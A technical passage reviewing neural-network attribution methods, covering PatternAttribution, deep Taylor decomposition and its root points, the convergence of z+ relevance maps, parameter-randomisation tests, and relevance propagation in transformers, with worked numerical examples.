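One possible explanation for this reversal is that ρ measures only linear dependence. In the example with two patterns, the linear estimator leaves a remainder of e + 0.5|y| in both features. Since y is symmetric around zero, |y| is uncorrelated with it, and ρ is a perfect 1. But only the inputs that activate the neuron affect the rest of the network, and among those the remainder still rises with y. The example shows that an estimator can get a perfect score and still credit the wrong feature, though it is unknown whether this happened in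 VGG-16.

The comparison also favoured the learned estimators. Both choose their patterns so that the remainder has no covariance with y, and that covariance is in the numerator of the correlation. With the formula as written, they score 1 on the data used to fit them, whatever the network. Scores below 1 presumably come from the change of images or from the way the experiment handled the rectifier. The held-out images rule out memorisation, but the learned estimators' higher scores show little more than that their patterns generalise to new photographs. The weight direction's low score is more informative, because that estimator was not fitted to the measure.

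Even there, ρ depends on the variance of the distractor. In the two-feature example, raising the variance of e from 1 to 4 raises the ρ of the weight direction from 0.55 to 0.76, and lowering it to 0.25 lowers ρ to 0.29, although the estimated direction is equally wrong in all three cases. A difference in ρ between two layers may therefore reflect the noise in those layers, so it is better to compare each score with the random control from the same layer than to rely on its absolute value.

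ρ has a more basic gap when the signal estimate is the whole input. No remainder is left to correlate with y, so the error does not lower ρ. Harbecke and colleagues showed that the problem extends beyond this case with an artificial estimator that keeps the signal and a fraction m of the distractor, S(x) = s + md. The remainder, (1 − m)d, is still pure distractor, so ρ equals 1. With m = 0.9, y = 0.5 and e = 2, the estimated signal is (2.3, 1.8) when the true signal is (0.5, 0).

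They proposed a new criterion, which is the best correlation between y and a linear function of S(x) minus the best correlation between y and the remainder. They intended the first term to measure how much noise is left in the signal, but it doesn't. For any estimator that satisfies w · S(x) = y, using w as the linear function makes the first term 1, so the criterion is the same as ρ. Detecting leftover noise would require measuring how much S(x) still varies among inputs that give the same y.

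### What happens when the patterns are chained

ρ scores one neuron at a time, but a heatmap depends on all the layers together. Sixt and colleagues found that something goes wrong in between. Using VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper network with shortcut connections between layers, they started the backward pass from two random vectors at the last layer instead of from the network's real output. If the later layers matter, the two results should differ at the input. For PatternNet and PatternAttribution the results ended up pointing in practically the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. PatternNet was among the fastest methods to converge, and PatternAttribution was slower.

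The formula for the pattern causes this. Each neuron's pattern is its weight vector multiplied by Σ, the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, and then rescaled. Multiplying any vector by Σ turns it towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. In the two-feature data with unit variances, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but their patterns point along (2, 1) and (1, 1), which are only about 18 degrees apart. Repeating this over many layers leaves little of the original difference in direction. Sixt and colleagues measured how strongly each layer's patterns in VGG-16 favour a single direction, using the ratio of the two largest singular values, and found a ratio above 6 in almost every layer.

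They could not prove that PatternAttribution has to converge, and their argument that it does relies on one set of fitted patterns. They also grant that convergence may be desirable for PatternNet if the common direction is the signal. That defence works if the map is meant to show what is in the image, but not if it is meant to explain one output among many. The maps from converging methods were nearly identical for the correct class and a random one, so they cannot show why the network classified an image as "cat" rather than "dog".

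The 2017 patch test could easily miss this. As Sixt and colleagues point out, most ImageNet photographs contain one kind of object, so a map that only highlights the object looks like a good explanation of the right class.

### Weak results on non-linear tasks

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested both methods on synthetic images in which T- and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background determine the label. An attribution was correct if it highlighted only pixels in the shapes. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear version of the task, as expected from the theory, but lost much of this advantage on most of the non-linear versions. They were weakest when the shapes moved and rotated from image to image.

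A likely reason is that a pattern is an average over the data, so a shape blurs unless it always appears in the same place. The exception supports this explanation. It is a non-linear task in which both shapes appear in every image, always in the same positions, and the label depends on whether they have the same sign. Here the two methods were the best of all 16 tested. They tend to highlight the shapes of both classes, whichever class the image belongs to, which is correct for this task. The result comes only from a fully connected network, because the convolutional networks did not train reliably in the software that the pattern methods needed.

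PatternLocal, the method in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tries to avoid both the averaging and the chaining. It turns the weights of a local linear model, such as LIME's, into a pattern without working inside the network. The covariance it uses gives more weight to nearby data points, so the pattern can differ from one region of the input space to another. To keep the amount of data it needs manageable, it works with a reduced set of features, such as patches instead of pixels, and regularises the estimate. It adds the assumption that there are enough real examples near the input to estimate how its features vary together.

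### Patterns combined with Integrated Gradients

Like the plain gradient, PatternAttribution fails where the output has levelled off and the slope is zero. Schwarzenberg and Castle built a test that combines this problem with a distractor. The inputs are x = z(1, 0) + e(1, 1). The target rises with the hidden quantity z until z = 1 and then stays at 1.

Let z = 1.5 and e = 1, so the input is (2.5, 1) and the output is 1. PatternAttribution gives both features a score of 0. Integrated Gradients, with (0, 0) as the reference, captures the output's rise over the first two-thirds of the path from the reference to the input. Its scores are about (1.67, −0.67), which add up to the output but give the second feature a nonzero score even though it is pure noise. Schwarzenberg and Castle's Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients follows the same path but uses PatternAttribution's modified gradients at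 each step, giving scores of about (1.67, 0).

This passes the test as they set it, since the informative feature gets a nonzero score and the distractor feature gets none. But the score of 1.67 is larger than the output, because the method still multiplies by the full value of the first feature, including the distractor. With e = −1, the input is (0.5, −1) and the score falls to 0.33, although z and the output have not changed.

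In a patch test on VGG-16 with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the combined method beat nine others, including the two it combines. Schwarzenberg and Castle caution that the ranking is definitive only against methods without adjustable settings, and that researchers dispute the test itself. PatternAttribution did about as well as Guided Backpropagation, two variants of SmoothGrad and a version of Integrated Gradients with many reference inputs. Its 2017 success was only against other signal estimators, since that patch test did not include these methods. A method whose assumption about the signal fits VGG-16 badly can thus do as well on the patch test as one whose assumption fits much better.

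### Other data and newer networks

Harbecke and colleagues applied PatternAttribution to a convolutional network that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The method mostly highlighted word pairs with a clear sentiment and gave common function words little or no credit. They judged the results by reading examples, which shows that the method runs on text and gives plausible results but doesn't show that the scores are right.

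In *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021) tested the methods on harder data, brain recordings from 88 adolescents looking at faces. These recordings are very noisy and their channels are correlated, as in the data that first motivated the Haufe correction. They removed the features that each method ranked highest and retrained the network. The results were mixed, even though patterns should be most likely to help with this kind of data. For PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the drop in accuracy differed reliably from the drop for the comparison masks only at some removal rates. They recommended SmoothGrad-Squared because it is the easiest to implement.

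They restate the formula for ρ but report no scores. Sixt and colleagues applied the pattern methods to ResNet-50 but measured convergence instead, and Harbecke and colleagues left scoring existing estimators to future work. The 2017 figures for ρ therefore describe one trained network with a simple layered design. The measure isn't restricted to VGG-16, because it needs only the inputs and outputs of a linear layer, and most newer architectures contain many of these. PatternNet is harder to transfer because its backward pass also needs a rule for every other operation in the network. Sixt and colleagues had to add support for ResNet-50's shortcut connections before they could run it.

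## Deep Taylor decomposition and the choice of root point

PatternAttribution belongs to a family of methods called layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. These methods start with the network's output for one class and pass it back through the layers as a quantity called relevance. The original method required relevance to add up to the same total at every layer, a property called conservation.

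Conservation doesn't determine how a neuron should divide its relevance. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out that a heatmap can satisfy conservation by spreading the output evenly over all pixels or by assigning all of it to the first pixel. Both heatmaps also meet their other requirement, that no score be negative. The existing rules for dividing relevance were mostly rules of thumb, and Montavon and colleagues set out to derive rules from calculus instead.

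### A Taylor expansion for each neuron

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point x̃ by its value there plus its slope times the distance:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

If f(x̃) = 0, the sum accounts for the whole output, and each term can serve as the score of one feature. Such a reference is called a root point. Montavon and colleagues imagine a photograph of a building whose root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. The difference between the two images contains only the building.

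Finding a nearby root for a whole network requires a slow search that can fail. The gradient of a deep network is also noisy, and a tiny, meaningless change to an image can change the output completely. Montavon and colleagues therefore expanded each neuron separately. A neuron with a rectifier is linear wherever it is active, so its expansion is exact and its roots are easy to find.

Take a neuron with output R = max(0, w · x + b), where b is zero or negative. In a network that simply adds up the outputs of such neurons, the relevance of each neuron is its own output. To find a root, start at the input x and move along some direction v until the neuron's output reaches zero:

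x̃ = x − v · (w · x + b)/(w · v).

Multiplying the difference x − x̃ by the weights gives feature i the score

Rᵢ = R · wᵢvᵢ/(w · v).

The rules differ only in the direction they use. The scores add up to R for every direction that is not perpendicular to w, so conservation holds.

The table applies four of them to a neuron with weights (2, −1), no constant term and input (1, 1), whose output is 1.

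| Rule | Direction of search | Meant for | Root point | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | The weights | Inputs that can take any value | (0.6, 1.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| z⁺ | The input, keeping only features with positive weights | Inputs that are never negative, such as the outputs of rectifiers | (0.5, 1) | (1, 0) |
| zᴮ | From each feature's lowest allowed value if its weight is positive, or its highest if negative, to its actual value | Pixels with a fixed range, here −0.5 to 1.5 | (0.57, 1.14) | (0.86, 0.14) |
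| z | The input itself | Any of these | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |

The w²-rule finds the nearest root, but this root may be an impossible input. If the features were pixels with values between 0 and 1, for example, the root's second value of 1.2 could not occur. The z⁺-rule avoids negative values because it only moves features towards zero. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a short workshop version of the work, lists positive inputs and a negative constant term as the rule's conditions. For pixels, the zᴮ-rule keeps the root between their lower and upper limits. With no constant term, the z-rule's root is the origin, and its scores are gradient times input.

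The second feature has a negative weight, so it lowers the output, yet the w²-rule gives it a positive score because its value is higher at the root (1.2) than in the input (1). This score describes the effect of having 1 instead of 1.2. Using the zero root compares 1 with 0 and gives the feature a score of −1.

Every root of this neuron has the form (r, 2r) and gives the scores (2 − 2r, 2r − 1). With r = 1, the root is (1, 2) and the scores are (0, 1), so all the credit goes to the feature that lowered the output. These scores are nonnegative and add up to 1. The root is a possible output of a rectifier layer and is closer to the input than the zero root is. Conservation and positivity therefore allow every split of the credit between the two features, from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

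### From one neuron to a deep network

In a deep network, the relevance of a hidden neuron also depends on the layers above it, so it no longer equals the neuron's output. Montavon and colleagues approximate it as the neuron's output a multiplied by a positive number c that summarises those layers. They argue that c depends only weakly on the layer below and treat it as constant. It then cancels out of the formula for the scores, and the rules for a single neuron apply unchanged. Their argument uses the z⁺-rule in the layer above, so every layer except the lowest has to use that rule. The lowest layer can use the w²-rule or the zᴮ-rule. (PatternAttribution instead learns its root points from data.)

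One test of the method used images of two handwritten digits side by side. The network had to return 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. The w²-rule and the zᴮ-rule both produced blurred heatmaps. Those from the zᴮ-rule covered the target digit completely and lined up well with it, but those from the w²-rule were not perfectly aligned. In tests on photographs with two much larger networks, the heatmaps covered whole objects, including both frogs in one picture.

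The measurements in these experiments checked that the scores added up to the output and that none were negative. A uniform map would also pass both checks, so the evidence that relevance reached the right pixels came from looking at the heatmaps, and much of the justification had to come from the theory.

### Roots outside the input's linear region

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) examines that theory, starting from the fact that a rectifier network is piecewise linear. A linear region is a connected set of inputs at which the network has the same gradient. An expansion that uses the slope in one region can be badly wrong in another, so the root point must lie in the same region as the input. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers, which leaves very little room around any input for a root point.

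Dividing the calculation into layers doesn't remove this restriction. Sixt and Landgraf proved that the allowed region for a root at a given layer is never larger than the linear region of the network above that layer.

Adding a second neuron to the worked example shows how a root can fall outside the input's region. Let h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) feed a neuron that returns max(0, h − 0.5). At the input (1, 1), the network returns 0.5, and the z⁺-rule gives scores of (0.5, 0). The root point for h is still (0.5, 1), but as we lower x₁ from 1, the network's output reaches zero at x₁ = 0.75 and stays there. The network's gradient is therefore (0, 0) at the root, while at the input it is (2, −1). Expanding the whole network around that root would give both features a score of zero. The z⁺-rule gets its nonzero score by combining the slope from the input's region with a root outside it.

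Montavon and colleagues required constant terms to be zero or negative so that the origin would always be a root. This guarantees an output of zero at the origin, but not the right gradient. If every constant term in a layer is −1, all its neurons are inactive at the origin and the gradient there is zero, so any input with a positive output lies in a different region.

### Fixed roots and moving roots

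Even if all the roots are in the right region, the result depends on whether they move when the input changes. Suppose each layer's root stays fixed for all inputs in a region. Sixt and Landgraf proved that the chain of expansions then reduces to a single expansion of the whole network. Apart from any relevance assigned to the root itself, the scores are

∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃),

where ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature. With a root of zero, this is gradient times input. The layer-by-layer method was supposed to be more stable than the network's gradient, but with fixed roots it gives that gradient back, multiplied by a difference.

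A root that moves with the input causes a different problem. To pass relevance down another layer, the method differentiates the relevance it has just calculated, and the derivative includes the rate at which the root moves. In the worked neuron, the relevance of x₁ is 2(x₁ − r), where r is the first coordinate of the root. Let r = 0.5 + k(x₁ − 1). At the input (1, 1), the root is (0.5, 1) and the scores are (1, 0), whatever the value of k. But the derivative of x₁'s relevance with respect to x₁ is 2 − 2k. If x₁ is itself the output of a lower neuron, this derivative affects how the method passes its relevance to the layer below. It is 2 when the root is fixed (k = 0), zero when k = 1, and −2 when k = 2.

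The theory limits where a root point may lie, but not how quickly it may change as the input changes. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of such changing root points could justify virtually any explanation. They contrast this with Shapley values, which four axioms determine uniquely. No comparable result determines a unique set of root points.

Smooth activation functions would remove the boundaries between regions, but each additional layer would add a higher-order derivative to the calculation. Transformers also have such higher-order terms, and their attention layers need their own propagation rules.

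These results undermine the theory as a reason to trust relevance propagation. They don't prove that every relevance map is wrong, because a practical rule such as z⁺ fixes its roots in advance and returns one definite map. But we need evidence from outside the theory to show that the map is any good.

### How often the roots fall in the right region

Sixt and Landgraf also measured where the root points fall in a small network with three ReLU layers, ten inputs, ten neurons per layer, random weights, and zero or negative biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs with outputs above 0.1, calculated the root points explicitly, and compared the gradient at each root point with the gradient at the input. Two points in the same linear region must have equal gradients, but points with equal gradients may not share a region, because a path between them might still have to cross another one.

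One of the rules they tested was the γ-rule, a later addition that lies between the z-rule and the z⁺-rule. Its search direction is the input with each positively weighted feature multiplied by 1 + γ. With γ = 1, the root for the neuron in the worked example is (0.33, 0.67) and the scores are (1.33, −0.33). As γ becomes very large, the rule approaches the z⁺-rule.

For the γ-rule with γ = 1, only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, although the theory requires 100%. For 13.85% of the roots, the network's output was exactly the same as at the input, so the difference between root and input could not explain that output. The w²-rule, the z⁺-rule and the zero root also fell below 100% on the gradient check.

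The network was untrained, but Sixt and Landgraf argue that one inconsistent network is enough to refute a general claim. They expect larger networks to do worse because they have more regions. The argument works as a refutation, but 38.70% is not an estimate for any trained image classifier. A user who wants an estimate for a trained classifier can run the same check, which only requires calculating the roots and comparing gradients.

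### Why heatmaps lose the later layers

The z⁺-rule has another problem besides badly placed roots. Two years earlier, Sixt and colleagues had found that its heatmaps hardly depend on the last layers of the network, which determine the predicted class.

For a given input, the z⁺-rule passes relevance from each layer to the layer below by multiplying it by a matrix. Each column contains the shares of one upper neuron's relevance that go to the neurons below. These shares are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the whole backward pass is a product of nonnegative matrices.

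Suppose every layer has two neurons. The left neuron always passes 70% of its relevance to the left neuron below and 30% to the right one, while the right neuron always passes 40% to the left and 60% to the right. If the left output stands for "cat" and the right output for "dog", the heatmaps change from layer to layer as follows.

| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" | Difference in the left-hand score |
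|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |

Each layer mixes the relevance further and reduces the difference between the two maps to 30% of its previous size. After six layers, both maps are within 0.001 of (0.571, 0.429), and a reader could not tell from either heatmap which class it was supposed to explain.

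The columns of a matrix without negative entries span a cone. Multiplying the matrix by another such matrix can only produce columns inside that cone, so with repeated multiplication the cone narrows until it is practically a single line. Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of such matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if the matrices approach a limit that has no zero column and no two perpendicular columns. A rank-one matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Heatmap software usually rescales the scores before displaying them, which removes the difference in size between these multiples.

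Negative shares can prevent this. Suppose the left-hand neuron passes on 1.5 and −0.5 times its relevance, and the right-hand neuron −0.5 and 1.5 times. Each neuron's shares still add up to 1, but the difference between the "cat" and "dog" maps now doubles at every layer. This is why gradient times input avoids the problem, although its maps are noisy.

Relevance mixes faster in some parts of a real network than in others. Fully connected layers meet the theorem's conditions. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input only from a small patch, so relevance spreads more slowly across locations. If the patch is a single location, the maps converge separately at each location.

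The convergence measurements on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 described above gave the same result for the z⁺-rule as for the pattern methods. The same convergence also appeared in a network with only six layers. At the input, two random starting vectors ended up with a median cosine similarity above 0.999999, where 1 means the same direction.

Apart from the z-rule, which amounts to gradient times input, DeepLIFT was the only method with modified propagation rules that passed the tests by Sixt and colleagues. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but negative weights let each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction and left the rest of the method unchanged, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. This is good evidence that the loss of negative relevance causes the problem.

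Adding a little negative relevance doesn't prevent convergence. A more general rule for relevance propagation weights positive shares by α and negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. The z⁺-rule is the case α = 1 and β = 0. The most common alternative, α = 2 and β = 1, still converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, the maps converged less strongly on VGG-16 but became rather noisy.

### Randomising the network's parameters

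A user can check for this problem without knowing the matrix theory. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a trained network's parameters with random ones, one layer at a time, from last to first. After each step, the experimenter recalculates the heatmap and compares it with the original. If the output has changed but the heatmap has not, the heatmap cannot be explaining the output.

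Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation failed this test. Sixt and colleagues extended it to more methods and measured the structural similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, which is 1 for identical images. On VGG-16, the similarity stayed close to 1 for one group of methods even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a z⁺ map. A nearly rank-one matrix would produce this effect, because the later layers could then only multiply a fixed map by a number, which may be negative. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its inverted version, and used the higher similarity.

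With the network's parameters unchanged, the converging methods' maps for the correct class and a random one again had structural similarities very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. For one photograph, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

### Mixing rules or subtracting maps

The usual remedy is a composite rule, which applies different rules to different layers. One version uses the z-rule in the final fully connected layers, where mixing is fastest, and the z⁺-rule or its α = 2 variant in the convolutional layers. Its maps change when the user asks about another class, which is an improvement over using the z⁺-rule throughout.

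Sixt and colleagues found that the improvement is limited. On VGG-16, randomising the later layers changed the brightness of different areas of the map but not the fine detail within them. Sixt and Landgraf give the example of a network whose last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 locations. The upper layers can adjust the heatmap's brightness on an 8-by-8 grid, while the z⁺-rule fixes the pattern inside each square. Such a map might show roughly where the evidence for "cat" lies, but it cannot show which details in that area distinguish a cat from a dog.

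Composite rules did not help with ResNet-50. That network averages over all locations before its final layer, so every location starts with the same relevance vector. Its last convolutional layers have only 7 by 7 locations, so a few convolutions are enough to mix relevance across the whole grid.

Other researchers scale the map for the chosen class and the map for the competing classes to the same total, then subtract the second from the first. This removes what the two maps have in common, but leaves very little if they are nearly identical. The resulting map varies more visibly with the class, but the subtraction doesn't recover the information lost in the backward pass.

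### The defence from question answering

Arras and colleagues (2022) defended relevance propagation by testing it on a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. They compared the heatmaps with masks showing which objects each question concerns, and the z⁺ heatmaps matched these objects particularly well. They suggested that the convergence problem might mainly affect networks with very many layers, although Sixt and colleagues had already observed it in a six-layer network.

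Sixt and Landgraf retrained the same type of network and reached an accuracy of 93.47%, close to the 93.3% of Arras and colleagues. For 1,000 cases, they compared the heatmap for the correct answer with the heatmap for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with the heatmap for the correct answer to a different question about the same picture.

Changing the question moved the highlighted areas, but changing the answer made no visible difference. Changing the question produced very large changes in about ten times as many pixels as changing the answer did. This is because the network combines the question with every pair of image locations before its final layers. The question therefore influences how strongly the neurons for each location respond, and the z⁺-rule uses those responses to divide relevance. The heatmap can therefore highlight the right object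 without depending on the layers that determine the answer.

Both results can therefore be correct. The heatmaps locate the objects that the question is about, which may be enough for some purposes. But a developer who retrained only the final layers to give different answers would see the same heatmaps. Comparing the heatmaps with masks of the relevant objects cannot reveal this, because the masks are the same for the right answer and the wrong one.

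### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder and colleagues (2023) concluded that the test itself is a poor way to rank methods. They showed that uninformative, noise-like maps can do well on it, because noise changes easily. They also pointed out that randomising the later layers leaves the earlier layers' responses intact. Channels with strong responses are likely to keep a large influence on the output, so even a good heatmap should change only partly.

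Yona and Greenfeld object that the outcome depends on the task. If a picture contains one prominent object, a trained network and a randomised one may both respond mainly to that object, so accurate heatmaps for the two networks would look alike. They designed simple tasks and used them to argue that some of the failures reported in 2018 may come from the tasks and not from the explanation methods.

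These objections weaken the test, because a method that passes may only be producing noise, and one that fails may be describing two networks that respond to the same things. The objections do much less to weaken the case for rank-one convergence, which is also supported by a proof and by tests that don't change the network's parameters. For example, a test can switch the class being explained from "cat" to "dog", which also leaves the network's responses to the picture unchanged. If the picture contains both animals, the two explanations should differ.

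*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) tries to explain why methods that fail the randomisation test can still produce clear heatmaps that do well in tests that cover parts of the image. It describes their backward passes as versions of a "Negative Filtering Rule", which removes negative contributions. The z⁺-rule does this to the neuron in the worked example when it replaces the scores (2, −1) with (1, 0). On this account, the same filtering makes the maps both readable and insensitive to the later layers. That fits the DeepLIFT experiment, in which removing the exchange between positive and negative relevance was enough to make the maps converge. A clear heatmap from one of these methods is therefore no evidence that the map depends on the class. To check whether it does, a user can calculate the map for a second class in the same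 picture, rescale both maps to the range 0 to 1 and subtract one from the other. If almost nothing is left, the map hardly depends on the class.

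## Relevance propagation in transformers

The propagation rules described so far suit networks that multiply their inputs by fixed weights and pass the results through rectifiers. Most current language models and many image models are transformers, which also contain other operations. A transformer divides a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), or an image into patches, and represents each as a list of numbers. Its attention layers combine information from different tokens. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, compares each query with all the keys, turns the results into weights, and uses these weights to average the values.

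Four parts of this design cause trouble for the older rules.

- Attention multiplies terms that both depend on the input: queries by keys, and attention weights by values. For the product 2 × 3 = 6, gradient times input gives each factor a score of 6, so the scores add up to 12.
- The softmax, which turns the comparisons into weights, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. If all its inputs are zero, it still returns equal weights instead of zeros.
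- Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so every result depends on every number in the list.
- Positional encodings supply the order of the tokens, which attention alone ignores. They affect the output, but most methods give them no score.

### How layer normalisation cancels the scores

The numbers 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so it returns 1 and −1. If the first number rises to 4, the mean becomes 2.5 and the standard deviation 1.5, and the result is still 1 and −1. Small changes to either number don't affect the result, so both gradients are zero. If the rest of the network computes 2y₁ + y₂ from the normalised values y₁ and y₂, the output is 1, but gradient times input gives both original numbers a score of 0.

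With three or more numbers, the scores can be nonzero but still sum to zero. Scaling all the inputs by the same positive factor leaves the normalised values unchanged, so the output has zero slope in the direction of the input, and this slope equals the sum of the gradient times input scores. For example, if the input is (3, 1, −1) and the output is the first normalised value, about 1.22, the scores are about 0.31, −0.20 and −0.10, which sum to zero apart from rounding. They still rank the first number highest, so a heatmap of them would look normal.

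In practice, software adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that gradient times input then passes on only a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the relevance. With a variance of 1 and a typical ε of 0.000001, that fraction is about one millionth.

### Holding the attention weights and statistics fixed

Ali and colleagues repair this by treating the standard deviation as a constant while computing the explanation. In the two-number example, the output then becomes (x₁ − x₂)/2, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.5. The scores are 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 1.

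Some relevance propagation methods treat the attention weights as constants. Suppose comparing a token's query with the keys of two tokens gives 1.1 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If the two tokens' values are 4 and 8, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. With the weights held fixed, this is an ordinary linear layer, so the two values get relevance scores of 3 and 2.

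The repair takes little code because it only blocks the gradient at the attention weights and the standard deviations, then runs gradient times input as usual.

Ali and colleagues tested the repairs to attention weights and layer normalisation separately and together. They restored words to a blank text in order of their scores and measured how quickly the model became confident in the correct class. On short movie reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847. Fixing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, fixing only the normalisation raised it to 0.907, and fixing both raised it to 0.908. On longer reviews, fixing only the attention weights slightly lowered the score. Most of the improvement on these texts therefore came from repairing layer normalisation.

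Fixing the attention weights also has a drawback, because the query gets no relevance for its effect on them. If a different query swapped the two weights in the example, the output would rise from 5 to 7, yet the query's score is zero. The token that supplied the query can still get relevance in other ways, such as through its own value.

### Propagating through the softmax

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) set out to include the queries and keys. Their method keeps the normalisation statistics fixed but passes relevance through attention in three steps.

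1. It divides the relevance of each product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two.
2. It passes the attention weights' relevance back through the softmax. If comparison i has the value zᵢ, and its weight sᵢ has relevance Rᵢ, the comparison gets zᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ ΣRⱼ), where the sum covers all the weights.
3. It divides each comparison's relevance equally between the query and the key.

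In the example, the two values get relevance scores of 1.5 and 1, as do the two attention weights. The first comparison then gets a score of 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5), or about −0.41. This score is negative because more attention to the first token means less attention to the second, whose value is higher. The second comparison equals zero, so its score is also zero.

| Rule | Relevance of the values | Relevance of the query and keys | Total (output 5) |
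|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 and 2 | −1.65 | 3.35 |
| Fixed attention weights | 3 and 2 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 and 1 | −0.41 | 2.09 |

AttnLRP loses more than half of the total here. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss because the softmax returns nonzero weights even for zero inputs. They argue that part of its output therefore comes from a built-in constant, and that a rule distributing the whole output among the inputs would attribute that constant to them.

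This is a reasonable argument for allowing some loss, but it doesn't determine how to divide what remains. Adding 1 to both comparisons changes their scores from −0.41 and 0 to −0.79 and 0.38, even though the attention weights and the output stay the same.

AttnLRP did better than the fixed-attention rule in most of Achtibat and colleagues' own tests. They removed tokens in order of relevance and measured the gap between the results of removing the most relevant first and the least relevant first. For LLaMa 2, the gap was 2.50 with AttnLRP and 1.72 with fixed attention on movie reviews, and 10.93 and 7.85 on Wikipedia text. On a question-answering task with Mixtral, the top-scoring token was in the correct answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with fixed attention. The difference was smaller for Flan-T5, at 94% and 91%.

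For a vision transformer, using the γ-rule in the linear layers mattered more than replacing fixed attention with AttnLRP. The γ-rule raised the fixed-attention score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP with the same γ-rule reached 6.19.

The same tests included two methods that use the attention weights more directly. Attention rollout multiplies the weight matrices of successive layers, leaving out the values and the layers between attention blocks. Grad-CAM, designed for convolutional networks, weights a late feature map by its gradient. Its transformer version uses the last attention map instead. On the movie reviews, both methods did worse than random scores.

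### Tests on language models with a known grammatical answer

Removing tokens creates unusual inputs, so a test that leaves the text intact is useful. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used subject-verb agreement as such a test. In "the keys on the table are", for example, the plural verb depends on "keys", not "table". They explained the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verbs, then checked whether the subject was among the two tokens with the highest relevance. Their benchmark contains 29,000 natural examples, and they counted only those the model got right.

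| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-attention propagation | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| ALTI-Logit | Not tested | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

(ALTI-Logit also holds the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed, but it does not trace contributions back through the feed-forward layers that follow attention.)

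Gradient times input was close to random on GPT-2 and not far above it on Llama, as expected from the layer normalisation example. Among the repairs, AttnLRP was best on Llama, but both fixed-attention methods beat it on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the models have similar components. The test also assumes that when a model chooses the right verb, it uses the subject to do so, although it could sometimes rely on another plural word nearby.

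*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports another comparison that favours fixed attention. The researchers hid one token at a time from the language model BERT and recorded how much its output changed. On short reviews, these changes correlated at 0.52 with the fixed-attention scores and 0.22 with the AttnLRP scores. On longer reviews, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Yet when the researchers removed tokens from the short reviews in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better.

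They suspect the softmax rule because its local approximation can miss the effect of removing a token altogether when a layer gives all tokens similar weights. This fits their finding that holding the weights constant helped most in the middle and later layers, some of which had flatter attention. But the evidence doesn't support one rule for every model, so users have to compare the two rules on their own model.

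### Relevance that belongs to positions

Both repairs leave out the positional encodings. In some transformers, the first layer receives the sum of a token's embedding (its list of numbers) and a vector for its position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that part of the sum's relevance belongs to the position vector. If an embedding value of 2 and a position value of 1 produce an input of 3, an explanation that reports only the token's share leaves out a third of the relevance and violates conservation.

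Whether a total falls short depends on where the calculation stops. Ali and colleagues measured relevance at the sum of the token and position embeddings, so each token's score included its position's share and nothing was missing from the total.

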